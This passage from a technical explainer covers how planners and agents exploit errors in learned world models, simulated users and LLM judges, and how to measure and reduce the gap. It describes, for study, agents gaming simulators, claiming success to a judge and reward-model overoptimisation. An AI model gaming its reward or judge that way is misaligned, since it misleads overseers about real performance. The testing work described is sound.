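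They made such tricks harder to find by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's predictions more random. A trick that depends on one particular wrong prediction then works less reliably. The table shows the average scores they reported for controllers trained at different temperatures, each followed by its spread, and adds the resulting gap.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Exploitation gap |
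| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. However, Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters in the model never fired at this temperature, whatever the agent did. Any policy would have scored well there, so the controller did not need to find a trick. A tester can check for this by scoring a random policy in the model. If that policy's predicted score is also far above its real score, the model is wrong about behaviour in general, not just about the behaviour the optimiser found.

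The controller trained at a temperature of 1.30 had the smallest gap, with nearly equal scores in the model and the real game, but it survived about a third less time in the real game than the controller trained at 1.15. At 1.30, the model had become too difficult for the controller to learn much from. Finding the best temperature also required testing controllers in the real game, which limits how far this remedy can replace real experience.

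*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber's work and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. Roboticists had seen the same failure since the 1990s in controllers trained in simulation.

### Measuring the gap

The basic check needs a model, a planner and an environment in which the tester can safely run the result.

1. Fix the planner and its budget, such as the number of plans it may try or the number of training steps.
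2. Let it optimise behaviour in the model.
3. Estimate the predicted return of that behaviour from new simulated runs.
4. Run the behaviour in the real environment from the same starting states, and average the returns.
5. Subtract the real average from the predicted one.
6. Do the same for a policy that nobody optimised in the model, such as the one that collected the data.

If the model is random and the planner simulated each plan only a few times, the winning plan's score partly reflects luck in those runs. Scoring the plan on new simulated runs removes the luck and leaves the model's error. The comparison policy shows how much error there was without optimisation. The robot's recorded behaviour has a gap of 0.007 in model A, so optimisation accounts for nearly all of the 0.7 gap.

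Detecting a large gap between the predicted and actual success rates doesn't take many real runs. In 100 trips by the shortcut, the observed success rate would usually fall between 12 and 28 per cent, far below the predicted 90. Establishing a gap of a few percentage points would take thousands of trips.

Yu and colleagues call this quantity XGap and propose it as a standard measure for world models in robotics and other physical tasks. They pair it with "lift", the real return of the optimised policy minus that of a baseline policy. Using both helps because a policy can have a large gap and still improve on the baseline. If a robot's success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent when the model predicted 90, the gap is 0.3 and the lift is 0.2.

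They also recommend deliberately attacking the model. The tester searches for action sequences or policies with the highest possible predicted value, subject to limits on the actions, then executes a safe subset and reports the gap between predicted and actual value, along with the failure rate. On a physical robot, safety filters may remove the plans that exploit the model most dangerously, so the measured gap may be smaller than the true one. For teams that can't run a full search, Yu and colleagues suggest at least checking whether the plans with the highest predicted scores work when a robot executes them.

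Few researchers report such a test. Yu and colleagues listed the main measurements in roughly forty papers that use world models for policy training, policy evaluation, executable plans or synthetic data, though they did not check every appendix. About a dozen papers measured whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly, but essentially none reported the exploitation gap. Many measured the real success of a policy trained in the model, which is usually the more resource-intensive half of the test. They could have obtained the gap by also reporting that policy's success inside the model.

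### Stronger planners and longer horizons

Measuring the gap between predicted and real success with one planner can miss errors that a stronger planner would find. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a predicted success rate of 0.9 and a real one of 0.2, while the model is right about all the others, none of which exceeds 0.6. A planner that samples 10 plans at random has about a 1 per cent chance of sampling such a plan, so a test with that planner would probably miss the error. The chance rises to about 10 per cent with 100 samples and 63 per cent with 1,000.

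The tester should therefore repeat the gap check with increasing search budgets and plot both returns. If predicted and real returns both rise, extra search is still helping, even if the gap widens. If the predicted return keeps rising while the real return falls, the planner is probably finding errors faster than it finds better behaviour. Guei and colleagues saw real performance fall in this way when MuZero searched more deeply in two Atari games.

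The same check works for the planning horizon. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) studies a planner that starts from a few action sequences suggested by a learned policy, then adjusts the actions by gradient ascent, in small steps that raise the predicted return. By default it uses five sequences, one round of adjustment and a horizon of three steps. Spieler and Behnke varied each setting in turn on three simulated control tasks. More rounds and longer horizons did not always help, and in some environments they made performance worse. They suggest an inaccurate model as a possible reason, especially when the planning horizon is longer than the horizon used to train the model.

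Real performance can also fall for other reasons. A longer horizon gives the planner more actions to adjust, so the same budget may produce a worse search. Plotting the predicted return helps to separate the causes, because a worse search should lower predicted returns too. Where the true rules are available, the tester can also run the same planner with them. A decline that appears only with the learned model comes from the model.

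### Rescoring a plan in other models

Testing a plan in the real environment may be too expensive or dangerous for a first check. A tester can instead train several models on separate parts of the data, optimise a plan in one and score it in the others. If the plan depends on an error that only the first model has, its score will drop in the others.

For example, suppose the delivery company trains five models on separate sets of trips, each with only two trips by the shortcut. Each model estimates the shortcut's success rate as the share of those two trips that succeeded. If the true rate is 0.2, there is a 4 per cent chance that both trips in a given set succeeded. In that case, the model trained on that set predicts certain success, and a planner using it takes the shortcut. The other four models' estimates have an expected average of 0.2, so rescoring the plan with them would usually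 expose the mistake.

Agreement among the held-out models is an independent check only if those models don't influence the search. If the tester reruns the planner until it produces a plan that all five models rate highly, the plan has in effect been optimised against all five.

A planner can make a similar comparison during planning by using an ensemble, a set of models that usually differ in their random starting values or training samples. The models should make similar predictions where data are plentiful but may diverge where data are scarce, so disagreement can indicate that a prediction is a guess.

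Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the company's software recorded failed shortcut trips as successes, all five models would predict a high success rate for the shortcut, and both rescoring and ensemble disagreement would miss the error. Models with the same design may also make the same errors where data is missing. An ensemble can also disagree about details that do not affect the return, such as the colour of an advertisement. Measuring disagreement about predicted returns avoids this problem, but cannot reveal an error that every model shares. The tester therefore needs some real runs of plans that the ensemble rates as safe, to find out how often its agreement is wrong.

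### When a model reverses the order of two policies

The exploitation gap concerns one behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by comparing two. Let J(π) be the real return of policy π and Ĵ(π) its return in the model, with the same reward function in both. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

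J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

So the model reverses the order of at least one pair of policies. Model A reverses the order of the two routes, but the uniformly optimistic model doesn't, even though it has a gap. The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which two reward functions, rather than two transition models, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

The paper's main theorem shows that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

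- The environment has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite choice of at least two actions.
- The policy set contains an open set. This means that it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in those probabilities.
- Neither the model nor the real environment gives all the policies in the set the same return.
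- The model and the real environment do not put all the policies in exactly the same order.

Under these conditions, the model reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies, so its errors cannot consist only of treating unequal policies as tied.

The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, small steps in that direction and the opposite direction give a reversed pair. If there are no reversed pairs, the two returns must increase most steeply in the same direction at every policy in the open set. Because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies. The two returns then rank all policies in the same order, which the last condition rules out.

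Reversals can still occur when the planner is limited to sensible policies. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, and for policies that choose one action in each state with a probability of at least, say, 99 per cent.

However, a reversal may be harmless. Model B underestimates the safe route's success rate, predicting 0.5 instead of 0.6, but with only one junction it still ranks all policies correctly, because taking the safe route more often is better in both the model and reality. Now suppose the robot is equally likely to start at this junction or at a second one, where the safe route succeeds with probability 0.6 and the shortcut with probability 0.4. Model B predicts both of these rates correctly.

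| Policy | Safe route at junction 1 | Safe route at junction 2 | Real success | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Second | 90% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.500 | 0.455 |

The model ranks these two policies in the wrong order because it underestimates how much the choice at junction 1 matters. But taking the safe route at both junctions is the best policy both in the model and in reality, so a planner that finds the model's best policy loses nothing. The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not how large the reversal is or whether a planner will act on it.

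A short list of policies is not an open set, so the theorem does not apply to it. The researchers found no simple conditions that guarantee a useful model without reversals for such a list. The tester can check a list by measuring each policy's return in both worlds. In the WebShop results for the Qwen model, two of the 21 pairs of agents were in opposite orders in the two worlds, although both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

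The theorem also does not cover environments with infinitely many states or those in which the agent sees only part of the state, such as the kitchen game, where the player does not know where the key is. The researchers leave these cases to future work. Because the reward function is the same in both worlds, the result does not cover errors in a learned reward model either.

### How far ahead a model is safe

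To exclude trivial reversals, the researchers introduce a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model. The researchers then use Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma to calculate how long the effective horizon can be before such a reversal becomes possible. In this version, d is the largest total variation error at any state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

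1. Write h for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). A policy's predicted return differs from its real one by at most B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d).
2. In a reversal larger than ε, the difference between two policies changes from more than ε in one direction to more than ε in the other. That is a total change of more than 2ε.
3. Each policy's return changes by at most B between reality and the model, so the difference between two policies changes by at most 2B.
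4. A reversal larger than ε is therefore impossible if B ≤ ε.

Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon,

H(ε, d) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)] / 2.

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. A worst-case error d of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the model 100 times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold.

That comparison keeps the tolerance fixed, although the largest possible return grows with the horizon. A tolerance of 1 is 9 per cent of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1 per cent at a horizon of 101. If the tester instead accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the largest return, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9d). This is about 12 for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001, so the safe horizon grows almost in inverse proportion to the error.

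Like Lobel and Parr's bound, this formula is the tightest possible using d alone, but most models will have reversals smaller than it allows. In two three-state examples with very inaccurate models and γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. A tester who knows only d cannot tell whether a model is close to its bound.

A tester with a usable bound on d can lower the planner's discount factor until its effective horizon is short enough to be safe. The guarantee then covers returns calculated with the lower discount factor. If the task depends on distant rewards, the lower discount factor may lead the planner to choose worse behaviour, even when the model does not reverse the ranking of any plans.

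### Keeping the planner where the models agree

Most methods for reducing exploitation make the planner avoid behaviour for which the model's predictions are uncertain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two well-known examples from offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of records. MOPO subtracts a penalty for ensemble disagreement from the predicted return. MOReL stops a simulated run when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

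The size of the penalty can change which route the planner chooses. Suppose five models predict success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 for the robot's shortcut. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is about 0.25. If the planner subtracts the full standard deviation, the shortcut scores 0.45 and the planner chooses the safe route, which scores 0.6. If it subtracts only a quarter of the standard deviation, the shortcut scores 0.64 and the planner chooses it. The penalty protects against model errors, but it also makes the planner reject some good behaviour that the data do not cover. If the shortcut's true success rate were 0.8, for example, the larger penalty would make the planner reject the better route.

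Results in *Dream-MPC* show that such a penalty does not always help. The planner uses several value functions to estimate the return beyond its short horizon, and calculates the uncertainty of a predicted state as

u = (mean of the value estimates) × (their standard deviation).

It subtracts 0.01 × u at each step. Multiplying by the mean scales the penalty to a task's rewards, but in a task with negative values it would turn the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty.

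Spieler and Behnke removed the penalty in four tasks, using models from an existing system called BMPC. In three tasks, average returns fell slightly, by less than the spread between training seeds. In the fourth, pressing a button, the success rate rose from 0.67 to 1.00. With only three seeds, one complete failure would account for the 0.67. They also added the penalty to the planners of BMPC and another existing system, TD-MPC2. It slightly improved BMPC in two of three groups of tasks but lowered TD-MPC2's performance in all three. They attribute the small benefit for BMPC to its more accurate value estimates.

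This penalty measures disagreement among value functions, so it can miss errors in the transition model. The planner has only one transition model, and if that model wrongly predicts that the agent will reach a familiar and valuable state, the value functions may all agree that the state is good. The comparisons above measure real performance, so they show whether the penalty is useful but not whether it reduced the exploitation gap.

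### Repairing the model

A program can also correct an error in the model instead of avoiding it. Ha and Schmidhuber outline a loop for harder tasks: run the current controller in the real environment, add the results to the data, retrain the model, train the controller in the new model and repeat. If a controller relies on a trick that works only in the model, its real runs add data in which the trick fails. The tester needs to measure the gap between performance in the model and in the real environment again after each round, because the next controller may exploit a different error.

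Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose a repair that requires no further interaction with the environment. People can often recognise an impossible event, such as an object passing through a wall, without knowing how to perform the task. In RENEW, an annotator compares two transitions and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the world model so that the preferred transition becomes more likely. The model's probability of agreeing with the annotator is

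P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions. Suppose the model gives probability 0.1 to a robot stopping at a wall and 0.3 to it passing through. Its probability of preferring the realistic transition is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. Training raises this figure by making the stop more likely relative to the crossing.

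The annotator has to judge whether a run is realistic, not whether it succeeds. In a maze, a run that passes through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so an annotator judging success might prefer it and reinforce the model's error.

RENEW most often collects preference labels for states where the predictions of three models in an ensemble differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes after training each model on 500 recorded transitions. They compared RENEW with the same training on states chosen uniformly, using 1,600 preference labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten seeds.

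| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform choice of states | RENEW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW had the higher average at every maze size, but its advantage was small in the two larger mazes, where the confidence intervals overlap. In a separate experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, uniform choice made the original model worse, while RENEW improved it.

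In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions, rather than a person, supplied every label, so the results do not show how well the method works when annotators make mistakes or cannot see what is wrong. Preferences also carry little information. When the researchers trained models from scratch, they needed around a million labels to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached with 1,000 recorded transitions.

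The maze results measure average accuracy and uncertainty, but not how a planner uses the repaired model. In the 10 × 10 maze, RENEW still leaves nearly 3 per cent of transitions wrong, and a single false opening in a wall can create a shortcut. Errors on which all three models agree are also less likely to be labelled. To show that the repair reduces exploitation, the researchers would have to run the same planner in the model before and after the repair and compare the predicted and real returns of its routes.

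## Exploitation checks on sequence models and language models

An exploitation check requires an optimiser and a score for it to raise, and a language model that simply continues a text has neither. Such a model makes mistakes, but nothing selects the ones that would raise a score. The check becomes possible when an agent trains or searches inside a language world model, when a program searches for the text to which a model assigns the highest probability, or when a program searches a model of states, actions and rewards for a high predicted reward.

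### Training an agent in a frozen simulator

For an agent in a language world model, the check has six steps.

1. Freeze the simulator, including its prompt, its sampling temperature and the check or judge that decides success. Otherwise a change in the score could come from a change in the simulator.
2. Measure the untrained agent in the simulator and in the real environment. The difference is the error that exists before anyone optimises.
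3. Train the agent in the simulator and save copies after increasing amounts of training. If the agent searches instead, let it compare 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidate plans.
4. Run each copy in the simulator on tasks held out from training.
5. Replay its actions in the real environment from the same starting points, then let it act there freely.
6. Read the runs that succeeded only in the simulator, and find the first false prediction that the plan depended on.

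Step 5 has two halves because an agent that acts freely may recover from a false prediction, which a replay does not allow.

The invented results below show what the tester is looking for.

| Training updates | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 4 |
| 200 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 400 | 80% | 52% | 28 |
| 800 | 95% | 41% | 54 |

The first 200 updates raise replay success by 14 points, and the next 200 by only 2. After that, the agent keeps improving in the simulator but gets worse in reality, so someone who saw only the simulator results would keep the last checkpoint.

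Reading the failed replays shows what the agent has learned. Actions in a language world model are often free text, which allows an exploit that a numerical model does not. An agent might write "take the brass key from the drawer" without having seen a key, and the model might continue as if the key were there. If such runs become more common with training, the agent has probably learned the exploit. If their share stays constant, the model may accept such actions from any agent. Restricting the agent to a list of legal commands would remove this exploit, but it would not stop the model from describing a nonexistent key when the agent opens the drawer.

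Without step 2, a tester could mistake ordinary error for exploitation. In Li and colleagues' TextWorld results, GPT-4o mini, which had not been trained in the world model, succeeded in every simulated run, but only 69 per cent of its action sequences worked on replay.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports the training half of the protocol. The Qwen Team generated 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that was not in the simulator's training data, and trained an agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two benchmarks of such tasks. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

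In its tool-use experiments, the team says that testing in real environments eliminates the concern that an agent's gains could come from exploiting the simulator. Real gains do show that the agent learned something that holds outside the simulator, but it may also have learned to exploit the simulator. In the table of invented results, the agent after 400 updates is 16 points better in reality than it was before training, yet more than half of its improvement in the simulator does not carry over. To rule out exploitation, the team would have to compare simulated and real success at several points in training.

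In the team's search experiment, an agent adapted to a peculiarity of its simulator. The simulated snippets withheld complete answers, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from about 2.5 page extractions per run to 4.0. An agent trained with a live search engine went down to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agent scored higher on the test with real searches, and the team presents its habit of opening more pages as a benefit of controlling the simulator. But the test score does not penalize extractions. If each extraction cost money, the habit could lower the agent's real return.

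### Simulated users

A language model that plays the user is a transition model for an assistant, because the user's reply is the assistant's next observation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) used such a model in what appears to be the closest published experiment to a sweep over training effort. Its agents handle customer requests by calling tools that change a database, and only the customer is simulated. An agent succeeds if the database ends in the required state.

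The researchers trained agents based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's sampling temperature to 0.1 for one agent, which makes the customer's replies predictable, and to 1.0 for another. During training, they tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher training rewards, and its test scores stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 updates and then fell sharply. The other agent earned less in training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1. The first agent had apparently come to rely on how one simulated customer talks. Overfitting to the training tasks would not explain the fall, because its scores on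 the same test tasks did not decline with DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4.1 was also a simulated customer, so the experiment does not show how the agent's success with real customers changed.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did test with people. They trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two language models judged each conversation. In the user study, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

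The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, which are comparable only within a row, and the results with people.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, unseen in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
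| People (win rate against the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and by about 12 with a held-out one, but people did not prefer the trained assistant to the untrained one. The confidence interval for its win rate is 46.5 to 54.9 per cent, so a small benefit or harm is possible. The two trained assistants score almost equally with the role-player, while the held-out simulator ranks them in the same order as people do. The held-out simulator was therefore useful for comparing assistants, but it overstated the improvement from training with the role-player.

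The same caution applies to *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which replaced GPT-5.5 as the training user with a simulator built from human conversations and kept the reinforcement-learning objective fixed. Across nine simulators that neither agent had encountered, the average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and it improved on every simulator. This is good evidence that the agent depends less on one simulator's quirks, but without a test on people, we don't know how much of the gain a real user would notice.

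### Searching for the most probable text

A temperature of 0.1 raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then appear about 98 and 2 per cent of the time, so the simulator nearly always chooses the most probable token. A program can go further and search for the most probable complete text. This search is an optimiser that uses the model's own probability as its score.

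Researchers encountered this early in machine translation. Translation programs commonly use beam search, which repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial translations by one token and keeps the most probable results. A wider beam keeps more of them and usually finds a more probable translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017) found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that widening the beam beyond a certain point made translations worse.

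In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested an English–German translation model using an algorithm guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of sentences. Exact search scored 2.1, and the most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of sentences.

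An empty text can be the most probable output because a long text's probability is a product of many numbers below 1. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping at once, the empty text is more probable than this translation. Non-empty texts still have a total probability of 0.999, but it is divided among a huge number of possible wordings.

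The model can be correct even though this resembles exploitation, in that a stronger search raises the score while the result gets worse. If one training example in 1,000 had a missing translation, 0.001 would be the correct probability of a missing translation for such data. A biased coin shows the same effect without any learned model. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence would almost never occur, and a typical one has about 60 heads.

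Researchers disagree about which explanation fits translation. Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as model errors. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attribute them more to searching for the most probable text, because random samples from their models matched the statistics of real translations better than beam search outputs did. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the probability the model assigns to an empty output with how often empty outputs occur in held-out data. A more accurate model would correct an inflated probability, but it would not make the most probable text typical of real translations.

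There is also no exploitation gap to calculate here, because a text's probability is not a prediction of how good the text is. In practice, a language world model should sample observations instead of always taking the most probable one. Suppose a stiff door opens on 40 per cent of attempts. In a simulator that always gives the most probable reply, the door never opens, even if the simulator's probabilities are perfect. If the door opens on 60 per cent of attempts, it opens every time in the same simulator, and an agent may learn a plan that doesn't include a second attempt.

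### Searching for a high predicted reward

The Trajectory Transformer uses beam search to look for reward. Janner, Li and Levine introduced it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021). They divide every number in a state, action or reward into intervals, so that a recorded run becomes a sequence of tokens, and train a model to predict the next token. Each step also includes the total reward still to come. To plan, the program generates likely continuations, but keeps those with the highest predicted reward so far plus the predicted reward to come. It executes the first action, observes the result and plans again. (Other trajectory models skip this search and generate actions from a requested high return, which raises a separate problem of cause and effect.)

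This system has a transition model, a reward and a planner, so the general exploitation check applies almost unchanged. The tester widens the beam or lengthens the plan, then compares predicted returns with real ones. The candidates are continuations to which the model assigns high probability, so the search tends to stay near the recorded behaviour. This should limit both exploitation and the scope for new behaviour.

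A search over a sequence model's predictions selects whole sequences, which include the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, so it can select lucky outcomes that the agent doesn't control. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a gamble pays 10 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always pays 3. A search that samples 50 futures of the gamble is almost certain to find one that pays 10, and it selects that future over the safe action. The gamble pays only 1 point on average, so the predicted return is 9 points too high even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

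Scoring the chosen actions on new simulated runs, as in the general check, separates this luck from model error. In this example the average falls to about 1, which matches reality, so the problem is in the search. If the planner replans after each step, the tester should run the whole planning loop inside the model, because a fixed list of actions doesn't change in response to what happens.

The same test works for text if the model also predicts reward, as Li and colleagues' world models do by predicting a success signal. A false success could then come from an error in either the predicted state or the predicted signal.

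### Simulator errors and judge errors

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the difference between simulated and real tasks into four parts: observations, actions, transitions and rewards. In language tasks, the reward often comes from a judge, usually another language model that reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Even if the simulator is perfect, an agent can exploit the judge, for example by persuasively claiming success.

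The tester can separate the two by changing one and holding the other fixed. The tester replays the agent's simulated runs in the real environment, and the judge rates both versions. A reliable check, such as a program or a careful person, then determines whether each final state meets the goal. For a simulated run, the check applies to the final state the simulator describes. Suppose the results are as follows.

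| | Simulated runs | Replayed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success according to the judge | 90% | 70% |
| Success according to the reliable check | 60% | 55% |

The total gap is 90 − 55 = 35 points. Moving from simulated to real runs while keeping the same judge removes 20 points, and replacing the judge then removes 15. In the opposite order, replacing the judge removes 30 points, and moving to real runs then removes only 5. The split depends on the order because this judge makes more mistakes on simulated runs, perhaps because the simulator writes "task completed" after a failed action. The tester should report all four figures, since a better judge would remove 30 of the 35 points without any change to the simulator.

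Swapping one component during training shows how it affects what the agent learns. Suh and colleagues changed the simulator and kept the same judges, so the differences between their trained assistants come from the simulators. But when the role-player's assistant gained 12 points with an unseen simulator, the scores came from the same judges that had rewarded it in training, and it may partly have learned what those judges score highly. When the researchers used recorded human conversations and three different judges, it beat the untrained assistant 55.4 per cent of the time. That test changed both the users and the judges, so it doesn't separate their effects. The decline in *LOGIGEN* is easier to attribute to the simulated customer, because a database comparison decided success.

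Researchers have varied optimiser strength more systematically for judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised single responses against a learned reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of many samples. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. As optimisation increased, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The experiments had no simulated environment, so the result concerns only judge error.

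Judge errors can also damage the simulator. *UserLM-2.0* is a user simulator trained to fool a discriminator, a model that distinguishes simulated users from real ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that the simulator could become easier to distinguish from real users when the discriminator was trained only once. Retraining the discriminator throughout the simulator's training prevented this.

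*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict observations and scores its predictions by similarity in meaning rather than using a language-model judge. It converts the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives a reward of 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. The paper describes this reward as harder to exploit than a language-model judge. A measure that is hard to exploit may still miss important errors, as BERTScore did with the missing target item.

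### Token entropy and disagreement as warning signs

Replaying every run takes a lot of resources, so a tester would like a warning sign available inside the simulation. The easiest to compute is token entropy, which is high when the simulator spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Like the confidence scores discussed earlier, it depends on wording as well as facts.

To remove the effect of wording, the tester can parse the same fact from many sampled observations and calculate its entropy. But this entropy is still low when the model confidently predicts a key that doesn't exist, and it does not distinguish the model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the game. If the game hides the key at random, even a perfect model is uncertain about its location.

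Several models together can make that distinction. For a parsed fact, such as whether the key is in the drawer, the tester calculates

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy. If two models both give the drawer a probability of one half, the average prediction and each separate one have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the disagreement is zero. If one model is certain that the key is there and the other is certain that it is not, each has zero entropy, but their average has 0.69, and so does the disagreement. Token entropy would give no warning in the second case, which is the one where at least one model must be wrong.

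Disagreement between models can reveal a fault only if they don't all share it. Phan and colleagues measured how often a GPT-5.5 agent completed customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. It succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real users and between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent with three frontier models as simulated users. The three simulated rates were within 2 points of one another but about 20 points too high. Training as helpful assistants may have given the three models a common fault. *OdysSim* (2026) found that some of the most heavily assistant-tuned models were among the least realistic simulated users. With two small pretrained Qwen models as users, the success rates were too low, at about 48 and 49 per cent. Adding one of these models to the ensemble would have produced a large disagreement, but it wouldn't have shown which model was more accurate.

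A tester can measure how useful a warning sign is by replaying a sample of simulated successes. The tester compares every false success with every genuine one and counts how often the false one has the higher warning score. If this happens in 90 per cent of pairs, the sign is useful for deciding what to replay, whereas 50 per cent is no better than chance. The tester should repeat the measurement on later copies of the agent, especially if training penalised high warning scores, because the agent may by then be exploiting errors that the sign does not detect.

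## Whether histories that reach the same state are treated alike

A planner can often reach the same situation in several ways. In the kitchen game, the player can open the drawer and lift the doormat in either order. The player has seen the same things either way, so every later command should have the same result. If a language world model predicts that the key turns in the lock after one order but sticks after the other, a planner will prefer the first order for no good reason. Treating different situations alike is just as harmful. If the model makes the same predictions whether or not the player has taken the key, the planner has no reason to take it.

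A model fit for planning therefore has to predict the same futures after two histories that lead to the same state, and at least one different future after two histories that lead to different states.

Reinforcement learning defines a state so that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is called the Markov property. A transition model that takes only the state as input satisfies it automatically, but a language world model reads the whole history and may predict differently for two histories that reach the same state. A related idea, bisimulation, treats two states as equivalent if each action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. This is stricter than value equivalence, which compares only the values for a chosen set of policies and functions.

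Next-token training doesn't guarantee either condition. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can use any earlier token when it makes a prediction. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that its design therefore doesn't inherently encourage it to condense the history into a belief state, a summary that keeps everything from it that helps predict the future.

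### Why a next-token test can miss the state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the two conditions into a test for worlds that work like a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, a finite set of tokens and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token. A forbidden token leads to a reject state that the automaton can never leave. A sequence is valid if it never reaches that state.

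A model that ignores the state can still pass the obvious test, which checks whether its most probable next token is valid. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row does not end the game. A move is valid if the column has room. Suppose a predictor gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the previous moves were. If each column holds up to 1,000 disks, (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent, of possible boards have no full column. Every move is valid on those boards, so the predictor passes the test on more than 99 per cent of states.

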